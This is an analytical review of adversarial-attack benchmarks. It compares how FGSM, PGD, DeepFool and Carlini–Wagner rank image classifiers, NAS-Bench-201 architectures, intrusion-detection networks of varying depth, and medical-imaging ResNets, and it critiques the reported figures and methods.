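| Carlini–Wagner, Torchattacks | 100% | 65.3 | 72.9% | 84.4 |

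The original DeepFool code and Foolbox's version have the same optimality, although Foolbox's fooled about 4 or 5% more of the images. Those extra successes hardly changed the area under the curve, perhaps because they required very large perturbations.

Zarras et al. used ART, so its versions of the attacks are the most relevant to the earlier experiment. ART's DeepFool left the undefended C1 with 21.9% accuracy, while Foolbox's reduced it to zero. The 24% accuracy that Simple CNN kept on MNIST under DeepFool could therefore be partly due to ART's implementation. The comparison is imperfect because Zarras et al. set no query limit, whereas ART's DeepFool used all 2,000 queries allowed on C1, and that limit may have caused some of its failures.

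The choice of library can also affect whether Carlini–Wagner appears to lower accuracy consistently across classifiers. ART's version lowered accuracy by about 94 points on C1 but only 54 on C5, while Foolbox's lowered it by 95 and 92 points. Someone using ART might conclude that adversarial training protected C5 substantially against Carlini–Wagner, even though every image could be changed in a way that fooled C5.

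Cinà and colleagues traced part of ART's problem to its code, which computes a separate gradient for each of the two logits in the Carlini–Wagner penalty. This takes two backward passes where one would do, so the attack runs out of queries sooner. Without a query limit, the extra passes would matter less, but they would still slow the attack.

The L∞ versions of Carlini–Wagner differ even more in consistency.

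| Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 | 94.3 |
| ART | 42.3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 62.4 | 38.8 |

The averages are almost identical, so a global ranking would rank the two programs about equally, but AdvLib's range is more than twice ART's. AdvLib's version fooled C3 on every image, so its score of 0.6 there reflects very large changes rather than failed attacks.

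PGD's scores also varied between libraries. In L2, Foolbox's version scored 86.4 on C5 and AdvLib's only 29.4, although both succeeded on every image. FGSM leaves programmers fewer choices, and its L∞ scores were the same in all five libraries that provided it.

A single default setting can change an attack's ranking. ART's Auto-PGD uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts use up queries at each budget, so the search ends before trying smaller budgets. This helped to lower average optimality on CIFAR-10 from 90.9 to about 26 in L1, which sums the absolute changes to all pixels.

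The choice of loss can matter just as much. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD's average L2 optimality was 36.2 in the original code, which used cross-entropy, and 95.9 in AdvLib, which used a loss based on the ratio between two differences in logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this ratio, so the loss does not depend on their scale.

AttackBench tests attacks with the libraries' default settings, so its results are useful to someone who intends to run a library unchanged, but a low score does not show that the algorithm itself is weak. The best curve also includes only the perturbations that the tested attacks found, so if they all missed a smaller one, their scores would be too high.

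Some published scores also do not fit the formula. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD failed on every image that C1 had classified correctly, so its L2 optimality should be zero, but the results list 66.2. The Foolbox scores for the four main attacks do not have this problem, since those attacks succeeded on most images. The error is a reason to check the success rate beside any surprisingly high score.

### How the four compare with newer attacks

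Of the four attacks, only PGD reached the top five on CIFAR-10 in either L2 or L∞. AdvLib's version came fourth in L∞ with an average of 93.2, behind two forms of Auto-PGD and the basic iterative method. DeepFool and FGSM were among the five worst in both norms, and Carlini–Wagner was among the worst in L∞.

DDN, which Rony and colleagues introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm*, was the top L2 attack on both datasets, with an average optimality of 92.9 on CIFAR-10 and 98.6 on ImageNet. It shortens the perturbation after a success and lengthens it after a failure. Rony also helped create AttackBench, but every attack faced the same limit, and none of the four attacks compared in this report is the team's own.

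No attack reached 100% global optimality, so even the strongest missed some smaller perturbations that others found, which is a reason to run several.

In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues described the leaderboard as continuously updated but reported results for the same 102 implementations and nine models, the totals also given on AttackBench's home page. *AttackBenchLib*, a later software package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, makes it easier to run the benchmark on other models and adds SuperDeepFool, the variant that corrects DeepFool's route to the boundary. The package's documentation gives no scores for SuperDeepFool. Running it on C3 and C4 would help show how much of DeepFool's unevenness comes from not refining its first successful perturbation.

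## FGSM and PGD on 6,466 network designs

FGSM and PGD produce much more similar robustness rankings of network designs after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Two research teams attacked the same 6,466 designs, one after ordinary training and the other after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the correlation between the two attacks' rankings was 0.487 after ordinary training and 0.998 after adversarial training.

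AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 models had different defences, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of architecture. In each study in this section, the networks all had the same kind of training and differed only in architecture and random starting weights.

### The designs differ only inside a small repeated cell

The designs come from NAS-Bench-201, a collection for research on neural architecture search (the automated design of networks). The networks differ only in the design of a small cell. Each network arranges copies of its cell in three groups, with a fixed residual block between consecutive groups.

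A cell has four nodes, and six edges connect each node to every later one. Each edge performs one of five operations:

- a 3 × 3 convolution
- a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring pixels
- 3 × 3 average pooling, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood
- a skip connection, which passes the values on unchanged
- "zeroize", which removes the edge.

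Five choices for each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many of these produce equivalent networks, which leaves 6,466 distinct designs.

Complexity can mean parameter count or depth, which often increase together, but these cells can differ in depth while having the same number of parameters. For example, a cell with two 3 × 3 convolutions can apply them one after the other, which makes it deeper, or side by side.

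### Networks of equal size can differ greatly in robustness

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked networks supplied with NAS-Bench-201 that had received only ordinary training. They used versions trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (tiny photographs in 120 classes), for a total of 19,398 networks.

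They ran FGSM at 11 budgets, and PGD, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack at seven budgets each, from 0.1/255 to 8/255. Square Attack uses no gradients and searches at random for up to 5,000 iterations.

Mean accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20% to 41% even among networks with the same parameter count. Jung and colleagues examined the 408 designs with exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions. Most of the 20 most robust designs applied one convolution after the other, and none had a convolution on the edge directly connecting the cell's input to its output. The researchers suggest that stacking convolutions may improve robustness.

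This is some evidence that depth can help when the parameter count stays the same. However, the mean includes budgets as small as 0.1/255, where an attack can lower accuracy only slightly. Including them favors designs that classify clean images better, so part of the stacked designs' lead may come from clean accuracy rather than robustness.

### What a rank correlation measures

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same networks. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The invented example below uses five networks and a test set of 10,000 images.

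| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | FGSM rank | Images correct under PGD | PGD rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 35% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 30% | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 25% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 20% | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation uses the squared differences in rank, which add up to 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. For n networks without ties, the formula is

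1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Kendall's correlation instead counts pairs of networks. The two attacks agree on which network is better in six of the ten pairs and disagree in four, so the result is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Jung and colleagues used Kendall's measure, while the 0.487 and 0.998 are Spearman correlations, so figures from the two scales are not directly comparable.

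The example also shows why ranks can mislead when accuracy is close to zero. If network A classified four more images (0.04% of the test set) correctly under PGD, it would move from third place to first and Spearman's correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If the PGD accuracies were 30%, 50%, 60%, 10% and 20%, the ranks and the correlation of 0.5 would be the same, but a few more correct images would not change them.

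A high correlation between the two attacks means that they rank the networks similarly, not that either attack harms every network equally. Both could severely degrade the same networks and barely affect the rest, and their rankings could still match perfectly.

### After adversarial training, the two rankings almost coincide

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained all 6,466 designs on images attacked with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They did this with three random seeds on each of the same three image datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. They then tested the networks with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 3/255 and 8/255. The PGD steps could cover 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations.

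Wu and colleagues also calculated correlations from the earlier team's results. These are the Spearman figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Accuracies compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |
| Clean and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |

After ordinary training, a design's accuracy on clean images predicts its rank under FGSM well but its rank under PGD poorly. After adversarial training, the designs rank in nearly the same order on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD. This is probably because adversarial training makes the loss less curved around each image, so FGSM's single step is closer in strength to PGD.

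The designs also vary widely in how well they learn, which helps push the correlations towards 1. *TRNAS* (2025), a later study that uses the same adversarially trained networks, lists the designs that ten search methods selected. The best has 79.6% clean accuracy, 53.5% under FGSM and 48.1% under PGD at ε = 8/255. The worst has 33.2%, 21.5% and 21.3%, so any reasonable attack would rank it below the best.

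Nine of the ten designs rank in the same order under FGSM and PGD. The exception, chosen by the CRoZe method, ranks fifth under FGSM with 51.4% and seventh under PGD with 42.7%. This gap of 8.7 points is the largest in the list, and the next largest is 5.4. At ε = 3/255 the same design has an ordinary gap of 0.5 points, so the 42.7% may be a mistake.

The 0.998 correlation also applies to only one kind of adversarial training, since Wu and colleagues trained against PGD and then tested with PGD. The FGSM-trained network from *SORA*, described earlier, held up under FGSM but failed almost completely under PGD. Mixing such networks with PGD-trained ones could produce a much lower correlation, even though all of them had adversarial training.

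### Accuracies near zero explain only part of the disagreement

PGD at ε = 8/255 is a severe test for an ordinarily trained network. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) object that it leaves the networks in the 2023 dataset with near-zero accuracy, a result they call "not informative". To avoid this, they adversarially trained 223 networks from a different collection of designs.

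Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, used FGSM to guide a search for robust designs because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to almost zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers behave well, used FGSM and PGD in its main tests instead of AutoAttack, a standard group of four stronger attacks. AutoAttack had pushed nearly all the models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy.

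The objection is valid but limited. If a network's rank under PGD depends on only a few images, chance will lower the correlation with FGSM, and the underlying correlation will be higher than 0.487.

When attacks reduce accuracy to near zero, the ranking of networks can also reverse for reasons other than chance. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would keep 10% accuracy under any attack, so it would outrank a good network that PGD had reduced to 1%. Valentim and colleagues had to screen out candidates that gave almost every image the same label, because these could appear very robust. It is unclear how many weak designs ranked higher for this reason in the 2023 results.

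But the PGD ranks at 8/255 must depend partly on the networks' designs. The PGD ranks after ordinary training have a correlation of 0.382 with those after adversarial training, while two unrelated rankings of 6,466 networks would rarely have a correlation above 0.03. The two teams' networks have different weights, so luck in one training run cannot explain the correlation.

Smaller budgets are a better test because the networks stay accurate enough for their ranks to be meaningful. Jung and colleagues ran several search methods on their results at ε = 1/255. The most successful was local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps those that help. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the designs it found over 100 runs.

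| Design | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the collection, chosen separately for each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Found by searching for clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Found by searching for FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

A search for designs with high FGSM accuracy found ones within 0.2 points of the best under FGSM, but they were about 11 points below the best under PGD and 31 points below the best under Auto-PGD. These accuracies are well above zero, so the design rankings do differ between attacks, at least near the top.

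After adversarial training, the choice between FGSM and PGD mattered much less for picking a design, although the two experiments used different budgets. When Wu and colleagues used local search to find designs with high FGSM accuracy at ε = 8/255, the results averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD. The design with the best average accuracy across their attacks had 48.2%, and even searching for clean accuracy alone gave 47.8%.

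Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, provide another check on the smaller budget. They used 15 quick measurements of each design, mostly made on untrained networks, to predict its accuracy after ordinary training. They trained the predictor on 80% of the designs and tested it on the other 20%. On CIFAR-10 it explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy, 88% under FGSM and 65% under PGD at ε = 1/255. Chance can therefore explain at most about a third of the variation under PGD at that budget.

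PGD results can be easier to predict than FGSM results. On ImageNet16-120, the same method accounted for 84% of the variation under PGD and 65% under FGSM.

These results suggest that FGSM and PGD agree more on ordinary networks than 0.487 indicates, but that they would still disagree substantially if the near-zero accuracies were excluded. Jung and colleagues attacked only one trained network per design on each image collection. Retraining the same designs from new random starting weights and repeating PGD would show how much of the ranking at 8/255 is repeatable.

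### The size of the derivatives predicts robustness only at small budgets

A network should be easier to fool if its outputs change quickly when its inputs change. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. For CIFAR-10 it has 30,720 entries, because there are ten outputs and 3,072 input values. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures its overall size.

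Jung and colleagues calculated this size for all 6,466 designs and compared it with the designs' rankings under each attack. It correlated well with the rankings under FGSM, and with those under the other attacks when ε was small. At larger ε, it no longer correlated well with the rankings under the other attacks, especially Auto-PGD.

This pattern fits how the attacks work. The derivatives describe the network at the clean image, the only place where FGSM computes a gradient. PGD and Auto-PGD compute new gradients as they move away from that image, and a larger budget lets them move further.

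The raw size of the derivatives is also a weak predictor if the outputs are logits, because multiplying the logits by a constant changes the derivatives without moving the decision boundary, as the rescaled model in the Carlini–Wagner example showed. A useful prediction has to consider the derivatives together with the gap the attack must close.

Jung and colleagues also tried a measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which describes how fast the slope changes in the direction where it changes most. Its correlations followed much the same pattern as those of the derivatives, so it helped little where the derivatives fail. Like them, it describes the network only at the clean image.

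Feng and colleagues found a similar divergence with a measurement that combines curvature with how the network's outputs change with its weights. At ε = 0.1/255, its Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.38 for all four attacks. As ε grew, the correlation rose for FGSM, weakened for PGD and vanished for Auto-PGD and Square Attack. They attribute this to accuracies near zero. That is probably right at 8/255, but it cannot be the full explanation at 1/255, where the best designs keep more than half their accuracy under PGD and Auto-PGD.

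Lukasik and colleagues had to combine the measurements to predict accuracy under attack, because no single one did well in their tests. The most important one alone accounted for 84% of the variation in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its predictions for PGD were worse than guessing the average every time.

### Neither team ran DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner

Neither architecture dataset includes DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, so the correlations cannot show whether either attack ranks designs more like FGSM or more like PGD. Later studies that reuse the accuracies have the same gap. The gap may persist because *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, presents the adversarially trained collection as a common framework for future work.

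Wu and colleagues did run AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and one of its four parts is FAB, a minimum-norm attack related to DeepFool. But AutoAttack counts an attack on an image as successful if any part fools the network within that limit, so we can't tell from its accuracy figure how large a change FAB needed or whether another part had already fooled the network.

A minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, would largely avoid the problem of accuracies near zero on the ordinarily trained designs. Suppose that PGD reduces two networks to zero accuracy at 8/255, but one is typically fooled by a change of 0.5/255 and the other needs 3/255. PGD at 8/255 gives them the same score, while a well-run minimum-norm attack would show that the second network typically needs a change six times as large.

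## One to five hidden layers: network traffic and handwritten digits

Adding hidden layers made networks that detect malicious internet traffic much easier to fool with FGSM, while digit classifiers with the same hidden layers became slightly harder to fool at the largest perturbation budget. A follow-up study of traffic classifiers found that FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method all succeeded more often against deeper networks. Neither study used DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner.

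### The same hidden layers on two kinds of data

Intrusion detection systems monitor computer networks and flag malicious connections. Many classify a record of each connection, which lists features such as its duration, protocol and number of packets. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University trained five fully connected neural networks on 78-feature records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of normal traffic and staged attacks. They trained five more on 784-pixel MNIST digits and attacked all ten with FGSM.

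The table gives the results at ε = 0.1, the largest budget. Recall is the share of malicious records that a network flags.

| Hidden layers | Units in each layer | Recall on malicious traffic | Accuracy on traffic | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 70.0% | 93.9% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 64, 128 | 53.3% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 64, 128, 128 | 28.5% | 85.7% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 64, 128, 512, 128 | 32.5% | 86.5% | 50.1% |
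| 5 | 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 0.0% | 80.0% | 45.1% |

Before the attack, every traffic network had a recall of at least 99.9%. FGSM lowered recall by 30 to almost 100 points, depending on the network. On digits, the drops in accuracy varied less, from about 40 to 53 points.

The advantage of depth appeared only as ε grew. At ε = 0.04, the four shallower traffic networks flagged 99.9% of malicious records and the deepest flagged 91.5%. On digits at that budget, the deepest network was the least accurate of the five, at 73.4% compared with 76.4% for the shallowest. This advantage could be due to a weakness of FGSM, whose single step can overshoot more at larger budgets if a deeper network's loss is more curved. Running PGD on the digit networks would test this.

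*CNN-Cert* (2018) offers a partial check on digits, using Carlini–Wagner and the related EAD attack against small convolutional networks. The L∞ change that fooled the network rose from 0.1145 with two layers to 0.1641 with eight, which suggests that depth helps, but the L2 change was 2.61 with two layers and 2.45 with six. The paper also calculates a size below which no change can fool the network. In L∞ this size fell from 0.0416 to 0.0237, so the true minimum could have risen or fallen with depth.

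### Why the two domains might differ

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the reversal to the number of inputs, which they think makes even shallow digit networks vulnerable. On their account, a traffic record gives an attacker few values to change until extra layers make the network more complex. Theoretical work does link vulnerability to input size, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. The digit networks choose between ten classes and the traffic networks between two. A budget of 0.1 means a tenth of the range from black to white for a pixel, but a tenth of a standard deviation for a standardised traffic feature.

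The digit networks also classified only 87% to 91% of clean images correctly, while fully connected networks can exceed 97% on MNIST, so they may not be typical of well-trained networks. Shrinking the digit images to about 78 pixels each and retraining the same designs would test the effect of input size more directly.

From the shallowest design to the deepest, the parameter count grows by a factor of 30 for the traffic networks (from 5,121 to 153,409) but only by a factor of four for the digit networks (from 50,890 to 199,178). The digit networks start out larger because their first layer connects 784 pixels to 64 units.

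Width also changes with depth, from 64 units in the shallowest network to 512 in the two deepest. Two steps add a layer without changing the maximum width. Going from two hidden layers to three lowered recall on traffic from 53.3% to 28.5%, and going from four to five lowered it from 32.5% to zero. The step from four to five adds only about 6% more parameters, so it is the study's best evidence that depth itself matters. Chance differences in training could still have contributed, since the study reports only one result for each network. Retraining each design several times, with 64 units in every layer, would separate the effect of depth from the effects of width and chance.

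### An accuracy of 80% with every attack missed

At ε = 0.1, the deepest traffic network flagged no malicious records, which made it useless as a detector, yet its accuracy fell by only 20 points, to 80%. The smallest drop among the digit networks was twice as large. The published figures imply that about 80% of the test records were benign, so the traffic network must have labelled essentially everything benign.

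Any study that reports only accuracy on this dataset would have the same problem. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* that 83.7% of the full collection is benign. Dividing the accuracy drop by clean accuracy helped with weak image classifiers, but it would not help here because the clean accuracies are all about 99.9%. Recall avoids the problem because it leaves out the benign records.

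### Three attacks agree that deeper traffic networks are weaker

In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy published *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which covers about 2,200 configurations. They used the same five arrangements of hidden layers and a corrected version of the traffic data. They varied the number of features from 12 to 123, tried three activation functions and trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

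The average success rates of FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method all rose with depth, and the two iterative attacks generally succeeded more often than FGSM. This is good evidence that the same models can be more vulnerable to several different attacks, but not that any of these attacks harms every model equally.

The three attacks are also closely related. elShehaby and Matrawy ran them with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so unless they turned on PGD's random start, their PGD and basic iterative method were the same algorithm.

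PGD's step size can reverse its ranking against FGSM on traffic data, as it can on images. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a network with two hidden layers on standardised records from UNSW-NB15, another traffic dataset. The network's accuracy under FGSM, averaged over budgets up to 0.3, was 71.3%. PGD used ten steps of varying size.

| PGD step size | Furthest that ten steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
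|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.50, before the budget limits it | 67.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.00, before the budget limits it | 67.4% |

PGD outperformed FGSM only when its steps could add up to the largest perturbation budget. Steps that fell short of the budget are enough to explain PGD's weaker results, although Rajhans and Khawarev say the problem is specific to standardised tabular data. PGD in the Carleton study seems to have mostly avoided this problem, since it usually did more damage than FGSM.

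### Fewer features helped, but only up to a point

Networks with more input features were generally easier to fool, except that attacks at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that a network with only 12 features relies heavily on each one, so any change affects an important feature. Those 12 features accounted for about 95% of the total importance in their statistical ranking.

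The smallest networks also detected clean attacks less well. The F1-score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.960 and 0.978 with 12 features and at least 0.995 with 30 or more. The researchers therefore recommend about 30 features for this dataset. The result does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because removing the least informative features also changes what the network learns to rely on.

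The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, mattered much more than dropout, which made little difference. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, Tanh maps every value into the range from −1 to 1, and ELU behaves like ReLU for positive values but levels off gradually for negative ones. Attacks succeeded least often against ReLU networks at every depth.

The study also measured how far each attack lowered the model's probability for the correct class. The median drop was large for the shallowest networks and small for the deepest, even though attacks succeeded more often against the deepest. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that deep networks make confident mistakes. This does not follow, because in a two-class problem a confident mistake requires a large drop in the correct class's probability. A small median more likely means that this probability barely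 changed for most records, while a minority changed label.

### A shallow network outperformed deep ones with adversarial training

elShehaby and Matrawy compared their recommended design, with one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and used all the features. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the shallow network, but more than 50% or 60% of the time against the deep ReLU networks. Against deep networks with Tanh or ELU, success approached 100%. The shallow network took about 8 seconds to train even without any adversarial examples, and its F1-score on clean traffic was 0.995.

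These results support the shallow design over the deep networks tested, but they do not show that simplicity can replace adversarial training, because the networks differ in depth, width and number of features as well as in training. Adversarially training the shallow 30-feature network would show whether the two approaches work better together.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although small harmful changes to the input still exist. This raises a more serious concern, because if they are right, the low success rates may reflect a failure of the attacks rather than real resistance. One way to check would be to run an attack that works without gradients, but they did not run one. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also found ReLU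 the best of eleven activation functions in adversarially trained image networks, but it measured robustness only with FGSM.

However, ReLU does not necessarily mask gradients. If a unit outputs zero and small changes to the input leave it at zero, its zero derivative is correct. Many image networks use ReLU, including VGG11, and gradient-based attacks regularly defeat them. The study does not establish whether the traffic networks are more robust or just harder to attack with gradients.

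Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, on records of phishing websites. An attack that estimates gradients left its average accuracy almost unchanged at 98.0%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 36.2% with fewer queries. Small changes to the input usually leave a tree's output unchanged, so the estimated gradients were close to zero. The result is a reason to test the Carleton networks with a gradient-free attack, but it isn't evidence that they would fail, because a ReLU network does not have this stepwise output.

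### Many of the altered records could not be real traffic

FGSM and PGD treat every feature as a number the attacker can adjust freely. If a feature records whether a connection uses a certain protocol, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can change its value from 0 to 0.1, but a real connection either uses the protocol or does not. Other features, such as the number of packets and the total number of bytes, depend on one another.

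elShehaby and Matrawy defend the method by noting that any real change to traffic eventually appears as a change to its features. That is true, but many changes to the features correspond to no possible traffic. A network could therefore do badly in their test without being easy to evade in practice. In the later study, they acknowledge that gradient attacks are not particularly practical against real intrusion detectors.

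*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) checked the output of seven attacks, including the four compared here, on a network-traffic classifier with three hidden layers. Up to 80.3% of the altered records broke the rules of valid traffic. Carlini–Wagner produced the lowest share of invalid records, probably because it makes small changes, while FGSM and PGD tended to alter every feature. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that none of its PGD examples for a botnet detector were valid.

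Requiring valid traffic can also change which model looks weaker. Grini and colleagues obtained more valid examples from their fully connected network than from more complex ones, and several attacks produced none on a convolutional network. However, they discarded invalid examples after the attack instead of searching for valid ones, so they may have missed some.

Zhang and colleagues built the restrictions into their attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, allowing changes to only 22 of 65 features. They used five attacks that need no access to gradients. When the models had to separate benign from malicious traffic, the average success rate was about 34% against a fully connected network with three hidden layers and 20% against a ten-layer convolutional network. When the models also had to identify the type of malicious traffic, the order reversed, with 25% against the fully connected network and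 28% against the convolutional one. The models differ in more than depth, but these results suggest that deeper traffic detectors are not always easier to evade.

### Minimum-norm attacks on other traffic and tabular models

The closest test from the same laboratory is Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*. They ran FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on fully connected, convolutional and recurrent (sequence-processing) networks, using two network traffic datasets. They used only one network of each type per dataset, so the experiment cannot show the effect of depth.

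The ranking of the attacks depended on both the data and the network. Carlini–Wagner was among the strongest on NSL-KDD, where it cut the recurrent network's accuracy by 90%, but among the weakest on UNSW-NB15. DeepFool was generally the strongest, and it cut the recurrent network's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 by almost 85%, while the others cut it by about half. On the convolutional network for the same data, though, PGD and the basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than DeepFool did. As in the experiment by Zarras et al., the results do not include how much DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed the inputs.

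*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) did measure size, on eleven tabular datasets that include no network traffic. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models tested, was the easiest to fool on the purely numerical datasets, the opposite of what the traffic studies suggest. Carlini–Wagner's success was highly inconsistent. Its search used ten values of c with only ten iterations each, so some of that inconsistency may come from stopping too soon.

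One result from He and colleagues shows why attack success and the size of the changes need to be reported together. On a dataset of speech sounds, Carlini–Wagner's average change to the inputs of logistic regression was zero and it altered no features, so the attack had returned the original records. They describe this as exceptional closeness to the original data, but unchanged inputs cannot change the classifier's prediction.

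## Image networks of different depth and size: studies that disagree

Studies of larger image networks disagree about whether deep, shallow or middle-sized models are the most robust. Part of the disagreement comes from the perturbation budget (ε). In a 2025 experiment, deeper transformers resisted PGD better at ε = 1/255 but not at 4/255. Most of the studies also changed something besides depth, such as the architecture family, image size or clean accuracy.

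The studies from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested convolutional networks designed in the 2010s.

### Medical scans seemed to favour simple networks

For *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues trained five networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans (OCT). Four were residual networks (ResNets) with 8 to 50 layers, and the fifth, CBR-LargeT, was a plain network with five convolutional layers. The researchers concluded that simpler models resist attacks better, and advised medical practitioners who cannot defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

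After ordinary training, every network classified between 95% and 97.5% of clean images correctly. The table gives their percentage accuracy under attack.

| Images | ε | Attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | FGSM | 88.8 | 24.6 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Chest X-ray | 1 | PGD | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin | 0.1 | FGSM | 92.8 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
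| Skin | 0.1 | PGD | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| OCT | 2 | FGSM | 88.6 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| OCT | 2 | PGD | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

The paper gives no unit for these budgets, but they are probably in 255ths of the pixel range, like its training budgets. For each set of images, the researchers chose the ε that produced the widest gap between the most and least robust networks, so the table shows the differences at their largest.

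The biggest gap is between CBR-LargeT and the ResNets, which belong to different families. CBR-LargeT is the shallowest network, but its large filters give it about 8.5 million parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues do not list parameter counts for the ResNets. The ResNets' depths fit the pattern of the compact versions designed for CIFAR-10, and at the usual width even the 50-layer version would have fewer than a million parameters. If they used that design, their most robust network was the shallowest but had the most parameters.

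Among the ResNets, the choice of attack could change which model was more accurate. On OCT scans, ResNet-50 was about 5 points more accurate than ResNet-8 under FGSM but 20 points less accurate under PGD. Both attacks targeted the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. The other two tasks have only two classes, so that is the wrong label, but OCT has four. FGSM is poor at reaching a specific label, which may be why the results under the two attacks differed most on OCT.

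### Adversarial training reversed the order on retinal scans

Rodriguez and colleagues then adversarially trained the ResNets and attacked them with PGD. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Images | Training ε | Test ε | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3/255 | 10 | 82.1 (94.0) | 74.1 (88.3) | 73.0 (84.9) | 61.1 (89.9) |
| Skin | 1/255 | 1 | 82.4 (88.1) | 74.5 (89.6) | 80.0 (88.0) | 74.9 (89.6) |
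| OCT | 10/255 | 4 | 47.3 (78.1) | 62.6 (71.0) | 57.1 (62.8) | 68.0 (88.7) |

Accuracy under attack fell with depth on chest X-rays but mostly rose with depth on OCT scans. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. ResNet-50's lead on OCT fits this suggestion, but ResNet-8 had the second-highest clean accuracy there and did worst under attack. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under PGD.

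The perturbation budgets may explain more. If the test budgets are in units of 1/255, the chest X-ray networks were tested on perturbations more than three times as large as those they had trained on, and the OCT networks on perturbations less than half as large. Training against large perturbations may also require a bigger network. On OCT, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 7 points and that of the smaller networks by 17 to 32. Size cannot fully explain the difference, though, because ResNet-32 lost more than ResNet-8.

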